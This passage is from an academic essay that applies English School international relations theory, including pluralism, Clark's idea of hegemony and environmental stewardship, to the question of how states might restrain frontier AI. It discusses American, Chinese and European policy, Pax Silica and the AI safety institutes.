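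Pluralists want states to have some rules in common, so Trump's reliance on national law is less pluralist than it sounds. Taken literally, a refusal of "any" global mechanism would exclude even a short list of prohibitions that every state accepted, though it would leave room for a bilateral deal. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump expressed support for dialogue and cooperation on AI at his September and November meetings with Xi, which a pluralist would welcome. The ministry's accounts are weaker evidence than his public words because Beijing wrote them, and Stan notes that the White House had published no account of its own by the morning after the September talks.

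Xi sounds more like a solidarist. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, EconoTimes reports, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control. However, shared standards can serve trade as much as safety. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that the day before the summit, Xi asked Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy. In the same speech, given to business leaders, he praised the many large models and start-ups that had emerged.

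China also combines calls for global rules with a defence of sovereignty. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 asks suppliers of AI to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws, and opposes the use of AI to interfere in their internal affairs. These aims are compatible, because a government can want many common rules but very little power to enforce them. The position does not fit neatly under either label. It is pluralist by Bull's 1966 test, which concerns enforcement, because China wants each government to be in charge of applying the common rules at home. But it goes well beyond coexistence by Buzan's measure, which concerns how much states share.

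Europe comes closest to the solidarist position. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 states that it aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law, and the Council of Europe has opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature. The European Commission can enforce the Act by fining providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also recognises loss of control, since its preamble mentions problems in controlling whether a model does what people intend.

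Yet the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so European states have kept control over the most sensitive uses. Outside Europe, the Act works by setting conditions for access to a rich market. An American or Chinese company may comply because it wants European customers, even if its government accepts none of the Act's values, so this influence does not amount to solidarity in Bull's sense.

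### Shared values or a shared wish to survive

Much of the disagreement is about whether states need common values to prevent loss of control, or only a common wish to survive. If the wish to survive is enough, pluralists can accept quite demanding safety rules, because the rules would serve coexistence. If states also need common values, the pluralists' thin programme may fail to prevent loss of control, even though this is the danger states should find easiest to agree on.

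Grotius offers some help to those who think survival is enough. The historian Richard Tuck, whose work Kingsbury discusses, reads Grotius as replying to sceptics who saw only a variety of local customs. On Tuck's account, Grotius started from something even a sceptic could hardly deny, that people everywhere seek and approve of self-preservation. Kingsbury thinks Tuck's work can help strengthen the rather weak foundations that Wight and Bull gave solidarism. It also brings pluralists and solidarists closer together, since a law based on self-preservation requires much less moral agreement than one based on liberal rights.

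Governments want to survive AI, but they also fear what a rival would do with it. Suppose that racing ahead increases the chance of losing control by *p*, a loss the government rates at *L*, and reduces the chance of domination by a rival by *q*, a loss it rates at *D*. If it weighs only these two dangers, it will race when *q* × *D* is greater than *p* × *L*. With *p* at 2 percentage points and *q* at 30, it will hold back only if it thinks losing control is more than 15 times as bad as domination. Two governments could therefore both regard loss of control as the worst possible outcome and still race.

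Values affect this sum through *D*, which is larger the more a government hates the way its rival would use power. But governments can reduce the pressure without sharing values. A credible promise of non-interference lowers *D*, because a rival's lead is less frightening if the rival is unlikely to use it to change one's political system. Inspections that show the rival is also holding back lower *q*. The pluralist rule of non-interference may therefore do more for safety than it seems to, though neither promises nor inspections restrain a government that wants to dominate others.

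There is some historical evidence that states can accept intrusive inspection without sharing values. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles and to admit each other's inspectors, who kept a permanent watch outside one plant in each country. The two governments still disagreed about property, elections and religion. The precedent is imperfect, because Mikhail Gorbachev was already reforming the Soviet system and the gap in values was narrowing. AI inspectors would also have to judge whether a model is dangerous, which is harder to agree on than a count of missiles.

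That judgment may reintroduce disagreements about values. Xi says that AI must stay under human control, but not which humans should control it. The Chinese Communist Party, an American company and a European court would give different answers. They may not need to agree just to prevent loss of control, because all of them have reason to want a model that its operators can correct and shut down, whoever the operators are. They could still differ over how much risk to accept in return for new medicines or faster growth, but governments can bargain over a level of risk more easily than over a conception of human rights.

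Relations between the United States and Europe suggest that common values are not enough for states to agree about AI. The two have more in common politically than either has with China, yet Trump rejects global rules while the European Union applies detailed rules of its own. This is evidence against the hope that liberal states would readily agree on AI if China were not involved, though it does not prove that common values are unnecessary.

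Joint testing would give better evidence. American and Chinese government testers could separately examine the same models with the same data and decide whether it was safe to continue training them. If their verdicts matched, or differed over technical points that further tests resolved, a shared wish to survive would probably be enough to set a standard. If they agreed on the facts and still reached different verdicts, the solidarists would be right that standards need some agreement on values.

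Standards also have to hold when governments have reason to break them. A government might learn that one of its own developers had briefly lost control of a model, while no foreigner knew about it. Telling a rival would be embarrassing and might reveal how advanced the model was. If governments gave such warnings to rivals anyway, that would support the pluralists, who think rivals can rely on thin rules. Telling only allies would suggest that thin rules work only among states that already trust one another.

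## Hegemony as a legitimate institution and American leadership in AI

Pluralists and solidarists both think of restraint as something many governments agree on. Restraint could also come from one government that the others allow to lead. Hegemony here means leadership by one or more powerful states whose position the others accept as legitimate.

Hegemony could be a quick way to restrain frontier AI, because many of the leading developers are American companies subject to American law. If other states trusted the United States to judge which models are too dangerous, it could set limits at home and persuade its partners to adopt them, without first getting nearly 200 governments to agree on a treaty. But the United States would have to be willing to take on this role, and other states would have to believe that it was acting in their interests as well as its own.

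### Why Bull left hegemony off the list

Bull's main reason was the balance of power. In a review, *Hegemony in International Society by Ian Clark* (2012), Buzan explains that the early English School mostly thought an international society could emerge only within such a balance. A state that escaped it could lay down the law to the others, and the society would become an empire. Hast, in a dissertation on spheres of influence, notes that Bull gave the Habsburg Empire, Napoleon's France, the Third Reich and "perhaps post-1945 America" as examples of states that had threatened to do this. Bull also thought international law would suffer, because its basic rules depend on reciprocity and a state without equals has little to fear from breaking them.

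Adam Watson recalled other reasons in Bell and Thatcher's collection. He had told Bull that every known system of states contained some hegemony. Bull agreed about the history, but he was writing about an ideal, a society of independent and legally equal states, which had influenced governments for centuries and dominated the years of decolonisation. As an Australian, he saw full independence as the natural goal for dependent territories, so hegemony could look like a defect the world was outgrowing. Wight distrusted this faith in progress and remarked that if hegemony was a failure, it was a permanent one.

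In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull distinguished three ways a great power may treat the smaller states around it. Under dominance, it uses force habitually and ignores their sovereignty, as the United States did in the Caribbean in the early twentieth century. Under primacy, it leads without force or threats, as the United States did in NATO. Under hegemony, it uses or threatens force only occasionally, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. Bull thought local hegemony could produce order, and observed that Soviet control had kept old territorial disputes, such as the one between Hungary and Romania, from surfacing. He also said that the order great powers provided involved "systematic injustice" to smaller nations.

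Ian Clark, the main theorist of hegemony in the English School, uses "primacy" and "hegemony" differently from Bull. Clark uses "primacy" to mean only that one state is much stronger than the rest, and "hegemony" to mean leadership that other states accept, which is close to what Bull called "primacy".

*The Evolution of International Society* (Watson, 1992) places systems of states on a spectrum from independence through hegemony and dominion to empire. Watson preferred a spectrum to sharp categories, and says that Bull came to accept the idea. A hegemon, which may be one state or a small group, can largely determine how the other states deal with one another but leaves them to run their own affairs. Under dominion, the dominant power also has some control over the other states' internal government, and under empire it administers them directly. No system has ever stood at either extreme,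 and Watson suggests that systems may swing like a pendulum towards the middle.

AI could blur Watson's distinction between hegemony and dominion. A government might use foreign models in its schools, courts and tax offices. If the supplier's government could change how those models behave, or cut off access to them, it would have leverage over the customer's internal affairs as well as its foreign policy.

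### Clark's argument

Clark made his case in a 2008 lecture, *World Order and Hegemony as an Institution of International Society*, then in an article, *Towards an English School Theory of Hegemony* (2009), and at greater length in a book, *Hegemony in International Society* (2011). He starts from the special status that international society has long given a few great powers, most visibly the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. He asks why it could not give such a status to a single state. He adds that hegemony is no stranger as an institution than war, which the English School already accepts.

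In Clark's account, hegemony consists of "special rights and responsibilities conferred on a state with the resources to lead". A state can acquire the resources by itself, but it needs other states to confer the status. Clark thinks the effects of concentrated power depend on whether the leader's position is legitimate. This separates Clark both from writers who regard any concentration of power as the problem and from hegemonic stability theorists, who expect it to produce stability.

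He borrows four conditions for legitimacy from earlier work on the great powers. The leader should not make its special rights too explicit, and it should obey its own rules, satisfy demands for just change, and bring in secondary powers where necessary. The first condition comes from Bull, who thought that great powers would provoke more antagonism than international order could bear if they spelled out their full position.

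Hegemony varies with how many states lead and how many follow. It is singular when one state leads, as Britain did in the nineteenth century, and collective when several lead together, as the great powers did in the Concert of Europe. It is coalitional when only part of the international system accepts the leadership. Clark's example is the United States between 1945 and 1971, and Buzan reports that Clark sees it as mainly a singular hegemon within a coalition, with a much weaker claim to lead the world.

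The period ends in 1971 because the United States abandoned the Bretton Woods monetary system that year. Under that system, it had promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price. The dollar's special role gave the United States great advantages, and the promise limited how far it could exploit them. President Nixon ended the promise without consulting the allies who relied on it.

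In 2008 Clark said that the hegemony he had in mind did not exist and would have to be built, which would require a fundamental change of direction by the United States and some accommodation by everyone else. He argued partly that problems such as climate change and the spread of weapons of mass destruction needed collective action at once, and that by the time power was more evenly distributed it might be too late. That reasoning is at least as strong for AI, if dangerous models may arrive within years. The same urgency also makes it tempting to accept whichever state is ahead as hegemon before it has taken on any duties.

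### The American programme

Donald Trump's administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan is based on the claim that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". It proposes to export American hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warns that these countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States did not meet their demand for AI.

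An executive order issued with the plan created a programme for these exports. It required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages, from chips and data storage to models, security measures and applications. The order also offered federal help with financing. A buyer could then get a working AI system from American suppliers without assembling the parts.

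Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, deals with the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy and chip manufacturing. According to the launch statement, quoted in Evertiq's *US launches "Pax Silica" initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026), the twenty-first century "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it", as the twentieth ran on oil and steel. LatestLY reported that the department called the group a "positive-sum partnership" that was not about isolating others. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, has said more generally that innovation, investment and technological leadership are the surest path to broad prosperity (The National, 2026).

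Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has connected American leadership in AI with safety. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed how to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Bessent did not think these talks would be happening if China were in the lead. In June, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (*US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026, a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks).

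In the same report, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a more specific argument. He said that even a six-day lead matters if Americans can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses in their software before China has a model able to exploit them. Together, these arguments make a serious case for an American lead. A lead gives the United States time to prepare defences and a chance to spread its own safety practices along with its products, and it gives rivals a reason to negotiate.

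Bessent's claim about China is hard to check because the United States has been ahead throughout the period. Beijing was already calling for international AI rules in 2023. His explanation could account for that, but so could the simpler one that China fears some of the same dangers. Both governments have reason to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, whoever is ahead. Awkwardly for his argument, if a country negotiates about AI because it is behind, the leader has less reason to accept limits, and staying ahead becomes a condition of the talks instead of something they might restrain.

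### Applying Clark's test

Clark's theory requires us to ask whose consent the leader seeks, what it provides in return, and what limits it accepts.

The United States has sought consent mainly from allies and useful suppliers, with some success. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch and 25 by August 2026. By then 35 countries had also signed a separate statement on access to AI and its development. This fits Clark's advice to bring in secondary powers fairly well, since Britain and Japan were there from the start and India joined later. But Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, with Canada and Mexico left out.

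The signatories have also consented to rather little. A government that wants reliable supplies of chips can sign without accepting American judgment about which models are safe to train. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a further declaration that ten governments, including the United States, endorsed in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. The declaration proposes working groups on innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, industrial hubs, and technology security. The technology security group might one day discuss dangerous models, but nothing in the list gives the United States a special right, or a duty, to restrain them.

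Pax Silica mostly provides what economists call club goods, benefits that members can keep from outsiders. Helberg announced a "Pax Pass" that would give partners faster processing for AI goods shipped through Panama. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some observers in the Indian debate called the group a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

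For AI risk, the leader would need to supply something closer to a public good, which also helps outsiders. Warnings about dangerous capabilities and repairs to widely used software would qualify. Lawder reports a small example. After Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, exposed major security weaknesses, the Treasury worked with the eleven largest banks to patch them and planned to help smaller American banks next. Where those banks share software with foreign ones, the repairs may protect both. Washington would have a stronger claim to leadership if it routinely offered the same help abroad.

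The American case is weakest on limits. An executive order of May 2026 asked companies to share advanced models with the government before release, but compliance was voluntary. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had put off signing a similar order, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He has since also rejected global controls on AI. None of this gives other governments a commitment they can hold the United States to, as they could with its promise to exchange dollars for gold.

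American officials also ignore Bull's advice not to make special rights too explicit. Trump said in May that the United States was "leading everybody", and Semafor quotes Bessent as calling it "the undisputed leader in the world". Mast compared America to a superhero and China to a supervillain. Bessent told CNBC that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". Supporters may see this as an offer of safer technology, but a foreign government that was not consulted on those values could reasonably see it as closer to dominion.

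### Who has accepted American leadership

Europe's response is mixed. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on 25 June that the European Commission had signed the declaration for the European Union, citing secure supply chains, coordination among trusted allies and new business opportunities. This consent is real but limited to those aims. The wider relationship was already under strain. Trachtenberg, in *The Rules-Based International Order*, recalls that Friedrich Merz spoke of an "epochal rupture" with the United States shortly before becoming Germany's chancellor. Merz was not talking about AI, but a government that doubts its protector in general will probably hesitate to trust that protector's assurances about a model that nobody else can examine.

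Public opinion gives the United States an advantage over China but not over Europe. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Europe has far fewer leading developers than either country, so people do not seem to base their trust simply on who has the most advanced technology. Governments, however, may follow their commercial or military interests rather than public opinion.

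A vote at the United Nations shows more directly how governments respond when Washington objects. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and many American allies voted in favour. The vote was about one panel, not American leadership in general, and a state can consistently support the panel and sign Pax Silica. Still, hegemony in Clark's sense should make other states reluctant to override the leader on a matter within its special role, and the states that approved the panel showed no such reluctance.

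Developing states have not responded as a bloc. India's signature matters because India has long avoided alignment with any great power, and it was also among the ten governments behind the San Francisco declaration. There is also opposition outside government. Rodriguez (2026), in *Indigenous communities, advocates launch network opposing Pax Silica*, reports on a campaign demanding that people come before "foreign profits". The report appeared on Bulatlat, a Philippine site sympathetic to such movements, and does not show how many people agree. Clark would still consider the campaign relevant, because he thinks a hegemon now needs acceptance from civil society as well as from states.

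China has refused to follow the United States and has offered an alternative. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become the exclusive game of a few countries and companies. A coalitional hegemon does not need China's consent, because by definition it leads only part of the world. But China's refusal matters a great deal for restraint, because China is the other main developer of frontier AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim of Pax Silica as building a coalition to compete with China. A leader with the full consent of such a coalition could still give China more reason to race.

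During the Cold War, bargains between the United States and the Soviet Union limited Soviet weapons, beginning with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. American leadership, though widely accepted in Western Europe and Japan, did not limit them directly, but it made allies less inclined to build nuclear weapons of their own. By analogy, legitimate American leadership in AI might discourage Japan or Britain from starting a reckless programme, without doing much to slow a Chinese one.

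### Whether using American AI counts as consent

Critics can fairly describe the American position as primacy without legitimacy. The United States has the strongest AI industry and uses that strength, for instance by restricting sales of advanced chips to China, but it has accepted few duties that other states could enforce. The complaint predates the debate over AI, and *Failing Hegemony* (Sinkkonen, 2020) had already called America's position as the leading superpower increasingly tenuous.

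Defenders of American leadership can reply that governments and companies abroad consent to it by freely choosing American systems, often over local products. These choices may be better evidence of consent than speeches at the United Nations. Watson's history gives this reply some support. He found that the hegemonies he studied involved a continual dialogue and a sense on both sides of the "balance of expediency", and he thought no hegemony could be effective without at least tacit acceptance. Defenders can add that followers may accept a leader they don't admire if they find the arrangement worth keeping.

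Buying American AI is weak evidence that a country accepts American leadership, because a customer can accept a product without accepting the seller's authority. Many people also use Chinese models, which are often free to download, and few would say that they have accepted Beijing's right to lead. The evidence is even weaker when a country has no good alternative, because it will keep buying American AI whatever it thinks of the United States. Its consent would be clearer if it followed American safety advice against its own interests, for example by withdrawing a profitable model because American testers had found it dangerous.

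Something like this has happened in aviation. For decades, regulators around the world largely accepted the judgment of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new Boeing aircraft was safe. Although nobody had appointed the FAA to this role, other countries deferred to it because it was competent and because American passengers flew on the same aircraft. Its special right was that foreign regulators repeated little of its work, and in return it had a duty to examine the aircraft properly. In Clark's terms this was a small, legitimate hegemony, and it began when other countries adopted American products.

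In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintained that it was safe to fly. The FAA grounded it a day later. Investigators later found that the agency had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and European regulators insisted on their own review before letting the aircraft return. The FAA had kept its expertise, but other regulators no longer assumed that it would put safety ahead of an American manufacturer.

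The same doubt would arise sooner with AI. The American government promotes its companies' models abroad, regards their lead as a matter of national security, and lets them decide whether to submit those models for testing. Foreign governments could trust its verdict on a model more if their own experts took part in the tests, or if it had ever stopped an American company from releasing one.

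## Environmental stewardship as a new institution and a possible model for AI

Clark wanted one state to take on duties towards the others. Alternatively, every state could come to accept a duty to keep AI safe, much as states now accept duties towards foreign ambassadors. Bull's five institutions are all centuries old, but some English School writers think that at least one new institution appeared during the twentieth century, which suggests that one for AI could still develop. In 1900 hardly any governments thought they had a responsibility for the global environment, and by 2000 nearly all of them said they did. The School calls this norm environmental stewardship.

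### How to recognise a new institution

Falkner and Buzan (2017), in *The emergence of environmental stewardship as a primary institution*, look for four kinds of evidence:

1. States voice a distinct value.
2. They create secondary institutions around it, such as treaties and organisations.
3. They build it into their own constitution and conduct.
4. It alters older primary institutions, such as sovereignty.

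"Constitution" here means the whole make-up of a state, including its ministries, its laws and its idea of what government is for. Checking whether older institutions have changed helps to distinguish a new institution from a new topic. Governments discuss many problems, from tuberculosis to money laundering, without changing their idea of what a state is. Falkner, in *Environmentalism and Global International Society*, argues that environmentalism did change that idea by widening the core purpose of the state.

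A practice can meet the criteria for an institution without succeeding. Sovereignty is still an institution even though governments often violate one another's sovereignty. States could likewise make AI safety an institution and still fail to keep AI safe.

*Change in international order* (Friedner Parrat, 2024) describes how an institution grows and declines. It begins when people attach norms and expectations to a practice. States then acknowledge it in words and actions, and usually formalise it in a treaty or organisation, although they don't have to. It declines when enough states withdraw their consent in the same way.

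Friedner Parrat's example is trusteeship, the idea that "civilised" colonial powers had a duty to care for the peoples they ruled. It arose in Britain in the late eighteenth century, in response to misrule in India by a private firm, the East India Company. People came to think that the company's right to rule depended on its duties to Indians. About a century later, at the Berlin Conference of 1884–5, the European powers adopted the idea for Africa, though some supported it only in words. Trusteeship is an uncomfortable precedent because it justified empire, but it does show that a demand on one powerful company can become a rule among states.

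### From nature protection to the Rio summit

Modern environmental ideas appeared in the nineteenth century, and campaigners in Europe and North America took them up. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2021), Falkner dates the first international environmental body to 1913. The First World War began a year later, and further attempts between the wars largely failed. In 1945, the founders of the United Nations did not make environmental protection a core objective.

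Politics at home changed this in the 1960s. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) persuaded many Americans that pesticides were killing birds and might harm people. In 1967 the wrecked tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled oil onto the coasts of Cornwall and Brittany. Falkner's *The Emergence of Environmental Stewardship as a Primary Institution* (2021) describes how an elite concern became a mass movement that affected elections. Within a few years the leading industrial countries had made environmental protection a general duty of the state. The United States created its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, with power to enforce limits on polluters.

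In June 1972, governments at the first United Nations conference on the environment, in Stockholm, declared that protecting and improving the human environment was the duty of all governments. Falkner compares this declaration to a constitutional moment. The conference had weaknesses. According to the French research institute IDDRI, the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe were absent because East Germany had not been invited, though China attended. Governments also disagreed about what kind of organisation to create, and settled on the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), with a secretariat in Nairobi and a budget of voluntary contributions.

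Many developing countries suspected that rich countries wanted to stop them industrialising. Over the next twenty years they accepted the norm but also changed it, as Falkner recounts in another chapter, *The Globalisation of Environmental Stewardship* (2021). By the Rio Earth Summit of 1992, governments spoke of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which meant all states had duties but rich ones should do more. Falkner treats Rio as the point when the norm became universally recognised.

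Governments have argued about the norm ever since. The United States, which had led in the early 1970s, never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. It left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. It is due to leave the underlying United Nations climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). It was officially absent from the COP31 climate talks in Antalya in November 2026. CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement* (2026) reports that the talks ended without a final agreement after a deadlock over fossil fuels.

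The rhetoric around America's withdrawal from the Paris agreement matters as well as the withdrawal itself. When Donald Trump announced the first exit in 2017, he called the deal unfair but still claimed to respect the norm of environmental stewardship, promising that America would remain the cleanest country on Earth. In September 2025 he told the United Nations that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". On Friedner Parrat's account, this rejection in both words and actions amounts to withdrawing consent.

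One state's withdrawal does not end an institution, even if that state is the strongest. The American position is also unsettled. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that American lawmakers and governors packed venues in Antalya and promised that their country would return to the Paris agreement "with humility". That phrase suggests they think their government has broken a rule.

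### What acceptance has done for emissions

The norm has had much less effect on the atmosphere than on diplomacy. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, and by 0.8 per cent a year after 2016. If the earlier rate had continued from 2016 to 2025, emissions in 2025 would have been about 8 per cent higher, or roughly 63 billion tonnes.

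The slowdown began soon after governments adopted the Paris agreement in December 2015, but the agreement may not have caused it, because solar and wind power also became much cheaper in those years. Ziebarth (2022), reviewing Falkner's book in *Book Review*, complains more generally that environmental issues and institutions overlap so much that readers may struggle to tell what caused what.

Governments have also promised less than their own goal requires. Even on UNEP's least bad path, warming passes the 1.5°C limit in the Paris agreement before coming back down by 2100. That path would require global emissions to fall 18 per cent below 2025 levels by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. Existing pledges would cut them by 5–8 per cent and 11–15 per cent by those dates if every country kept its pledge, and many probably will not. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C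 this century if countries fully carried out their pledges, and 2.8°C under the policies then in place.

Falkner acknowledges this, and in the 2021 interview he called the norm more procedural than substantive. Governments feel obliged to take part in environmental negotiations, but much less obliged to carry out what they agree. A state that fails to do so attracts criticism, but nobody questions its membership of international society. Falkner had concluded in an earlier chapter, *Global Environmental Responsibility in International Society* (2020), that the norm "is still honoured more in the breach than in the observance".

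The ozone layer is the main exception. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit the chemicals responsible. They later tightened the limits, and production of the worst chemicals almost stopped. A few companies made most of these chemicals and were able to develop substitutes.

### Public concern about AI

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a duty on every state to prevent AI developed on its territory from causing a catastrophe at home or abroad. The American public might well support it. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in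 Data compared five surveys in November, and in every one more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

However, the polls measure worry, and worry alone did not make environmental protection a duty of the state. A person who is "somewhat concerned" about human survival may still choose a candidate based on food prices. By 1970 the environmental movement had members, lawyers and campaigns, and politicians thought they could lose elections because of it. The polls do not show that concern about AI is this organized or that politicians fear losing elections over it.

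Concern also varies by region. In a 32-country survey by Ipsos in 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A similar division existed at Stockholm, where poorer countries feared losing the benefits of industry. Overcoming that division took two decades and a redefinition of the norm. A duty to keep AI safe would probably need a similar bargain, in which countries without leading AI developers get access to the technology in return for supporting restraint.

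Environmental stewardship passed from world society to the society of states, since scientists and campaigners took it up before governments did. Something similar has begun with AI. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. This has no close parallel in the environmental movement, which oil companies did not found. The AI companies' support gives the warning more authority, but it also lets sceptics say that the companies are advertising their products or seeking rules that would keep out competitors.

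Governments have voiced the value as well, though less clearly than they did at Stockholm. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. But their declaration placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on those developing the technology, who are mostly companies, whereas the Stockholm declaration had placed the duty on governments.

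### The safety institutes

Governments have set up secondary institutions for AI faster than they did for the environment. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Several other countries followed, and in November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a founding member, but in February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes.

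Staff at the AI safety institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and try to bypass the models' safeguards. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The companies gave them access voluntarily, and neither institute could stop a release, whereas the environmental agencies of the 1970s could take polluters to court.

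The word "safety" has since gone out of favour. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the United States renamed its body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

A change of name does not necessarily mean a change of work. The British institute said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and not address bias or free speech. This narrower focus could even make the norm clearer, because "AI safety" had covered everything from unfair hiring software to human extinction. But it is hard to imagine the governments of the 1970s taking the word "environment" out of UNEP's name two years after Stockholm, and governments that avoid naming a value are probably not yet committed to it.

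Few of the other secondary institutions have much power. *Artificial Intelligence in International Society* (Iskandar, Rasyida and Pradana, 2026) compares three sets of rules: the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's AI Act. Only the Act is legally binding. The others may still matter, since UNEP also began with little money and no enforcement power.

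### Whether governments answer to the norm

The European Union has gone furthest in building the duty into its law and conduct, because the AI Act makes the safety of the largest models a matter for public authorities. The American federal government still asks companies to submit their models voluntarily. China regulates AI services in detail, but many of its rules deal with political content as well as safety, so they are ambiguous evidence that it accepts a duty to prevent catastrophe.

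The American record is mixed by Bull's test of whether a government tries to justify a breach. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He treated concern about safety as a mistake and did not try to justify neglecting it.

When Trump said in September 2026 that "Our guardrail is the DOJ," he rejected any duty to other states but accepted that AI should have a guardrail and that the American government should provide it. Leading countries similarly accepted environmental protection as a duty to their own citizens shortly before they accepted it as a duty to everyone. Xi says in public that AI must stay under human control. Neither leader has faced a situation where the norm clearly required him to give up something valuable, so we cannot tell how far they would act on their words.

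AI has hardly changed the older institutions. At Stockholm, governments slightly altered the meaning of sovereignty by combining a state's right to exploit its own resources with a responsibility not to damage the environment beyond its borders. No comparable principle for AI has won general acceptance. The closest thing to a change in practice may be that the British institute, a government body, has examined unreleased models from American companies. The companies gave permission, and Britain is a close ally of the United States. China is unlikely to accept the same arrangement soon.

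### How far the comparison holds

Environmental damage often builds up gradually and in public view. People could see dead birds and oil on beaches, and governments that acted late could still prevent some of the harm. A developer could lose control of a model inside a data centre without anybody outside knowing, and the first unmistakable sign might come too late. Some environmental problems are also hard to see, since carbon dioxide is invisible and scientists needed instruments to find the ozone hole. AI also causes visible harm when criminals use it, but this may push governments to act against fraud and hacking without addressing loss of control.

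Partial compliance may also be worth less for AI than for climate change. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting reduces warming a little, whatever other countries do, whereas one careless AI developer could be enough to cause a disaster. Partial compliance would still help. Suppose that ten developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over a decade. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). If nine of them reduced their risk almost to zero, the total would fall to about 5 per cent. This benefit would shrink if the tenth developer used the others' restraint to move ahead faster and took greater risks.

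Military advantage is the most serious difference. Chatham House, the London think tank, observes in a collection of essays on AI that the winners of the technological race can expect military as well as economic gains. A country that cuts its emissions may pay more for electricity, but it doesn't normally expose itself to attack. Even so, governments have been reluctant to apply environmental rules to their armed forces, and the Paris agreement does not oblige them to report military emissions separately.

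Falkner's findings make this difference more worrying. He concludes that environmental stewardship expanded diplomacy and international law and led states to somewhat reinterpret sovereignty, but had little or no effect on the balance of power, war, great-power management or nationalism. The last four are the institutions most closely involved in the competition over AI. The environmental precedent therefore suggests that a norm can flourish where it does not threaten a state's security, but gives little reason to think it would survive where it does.

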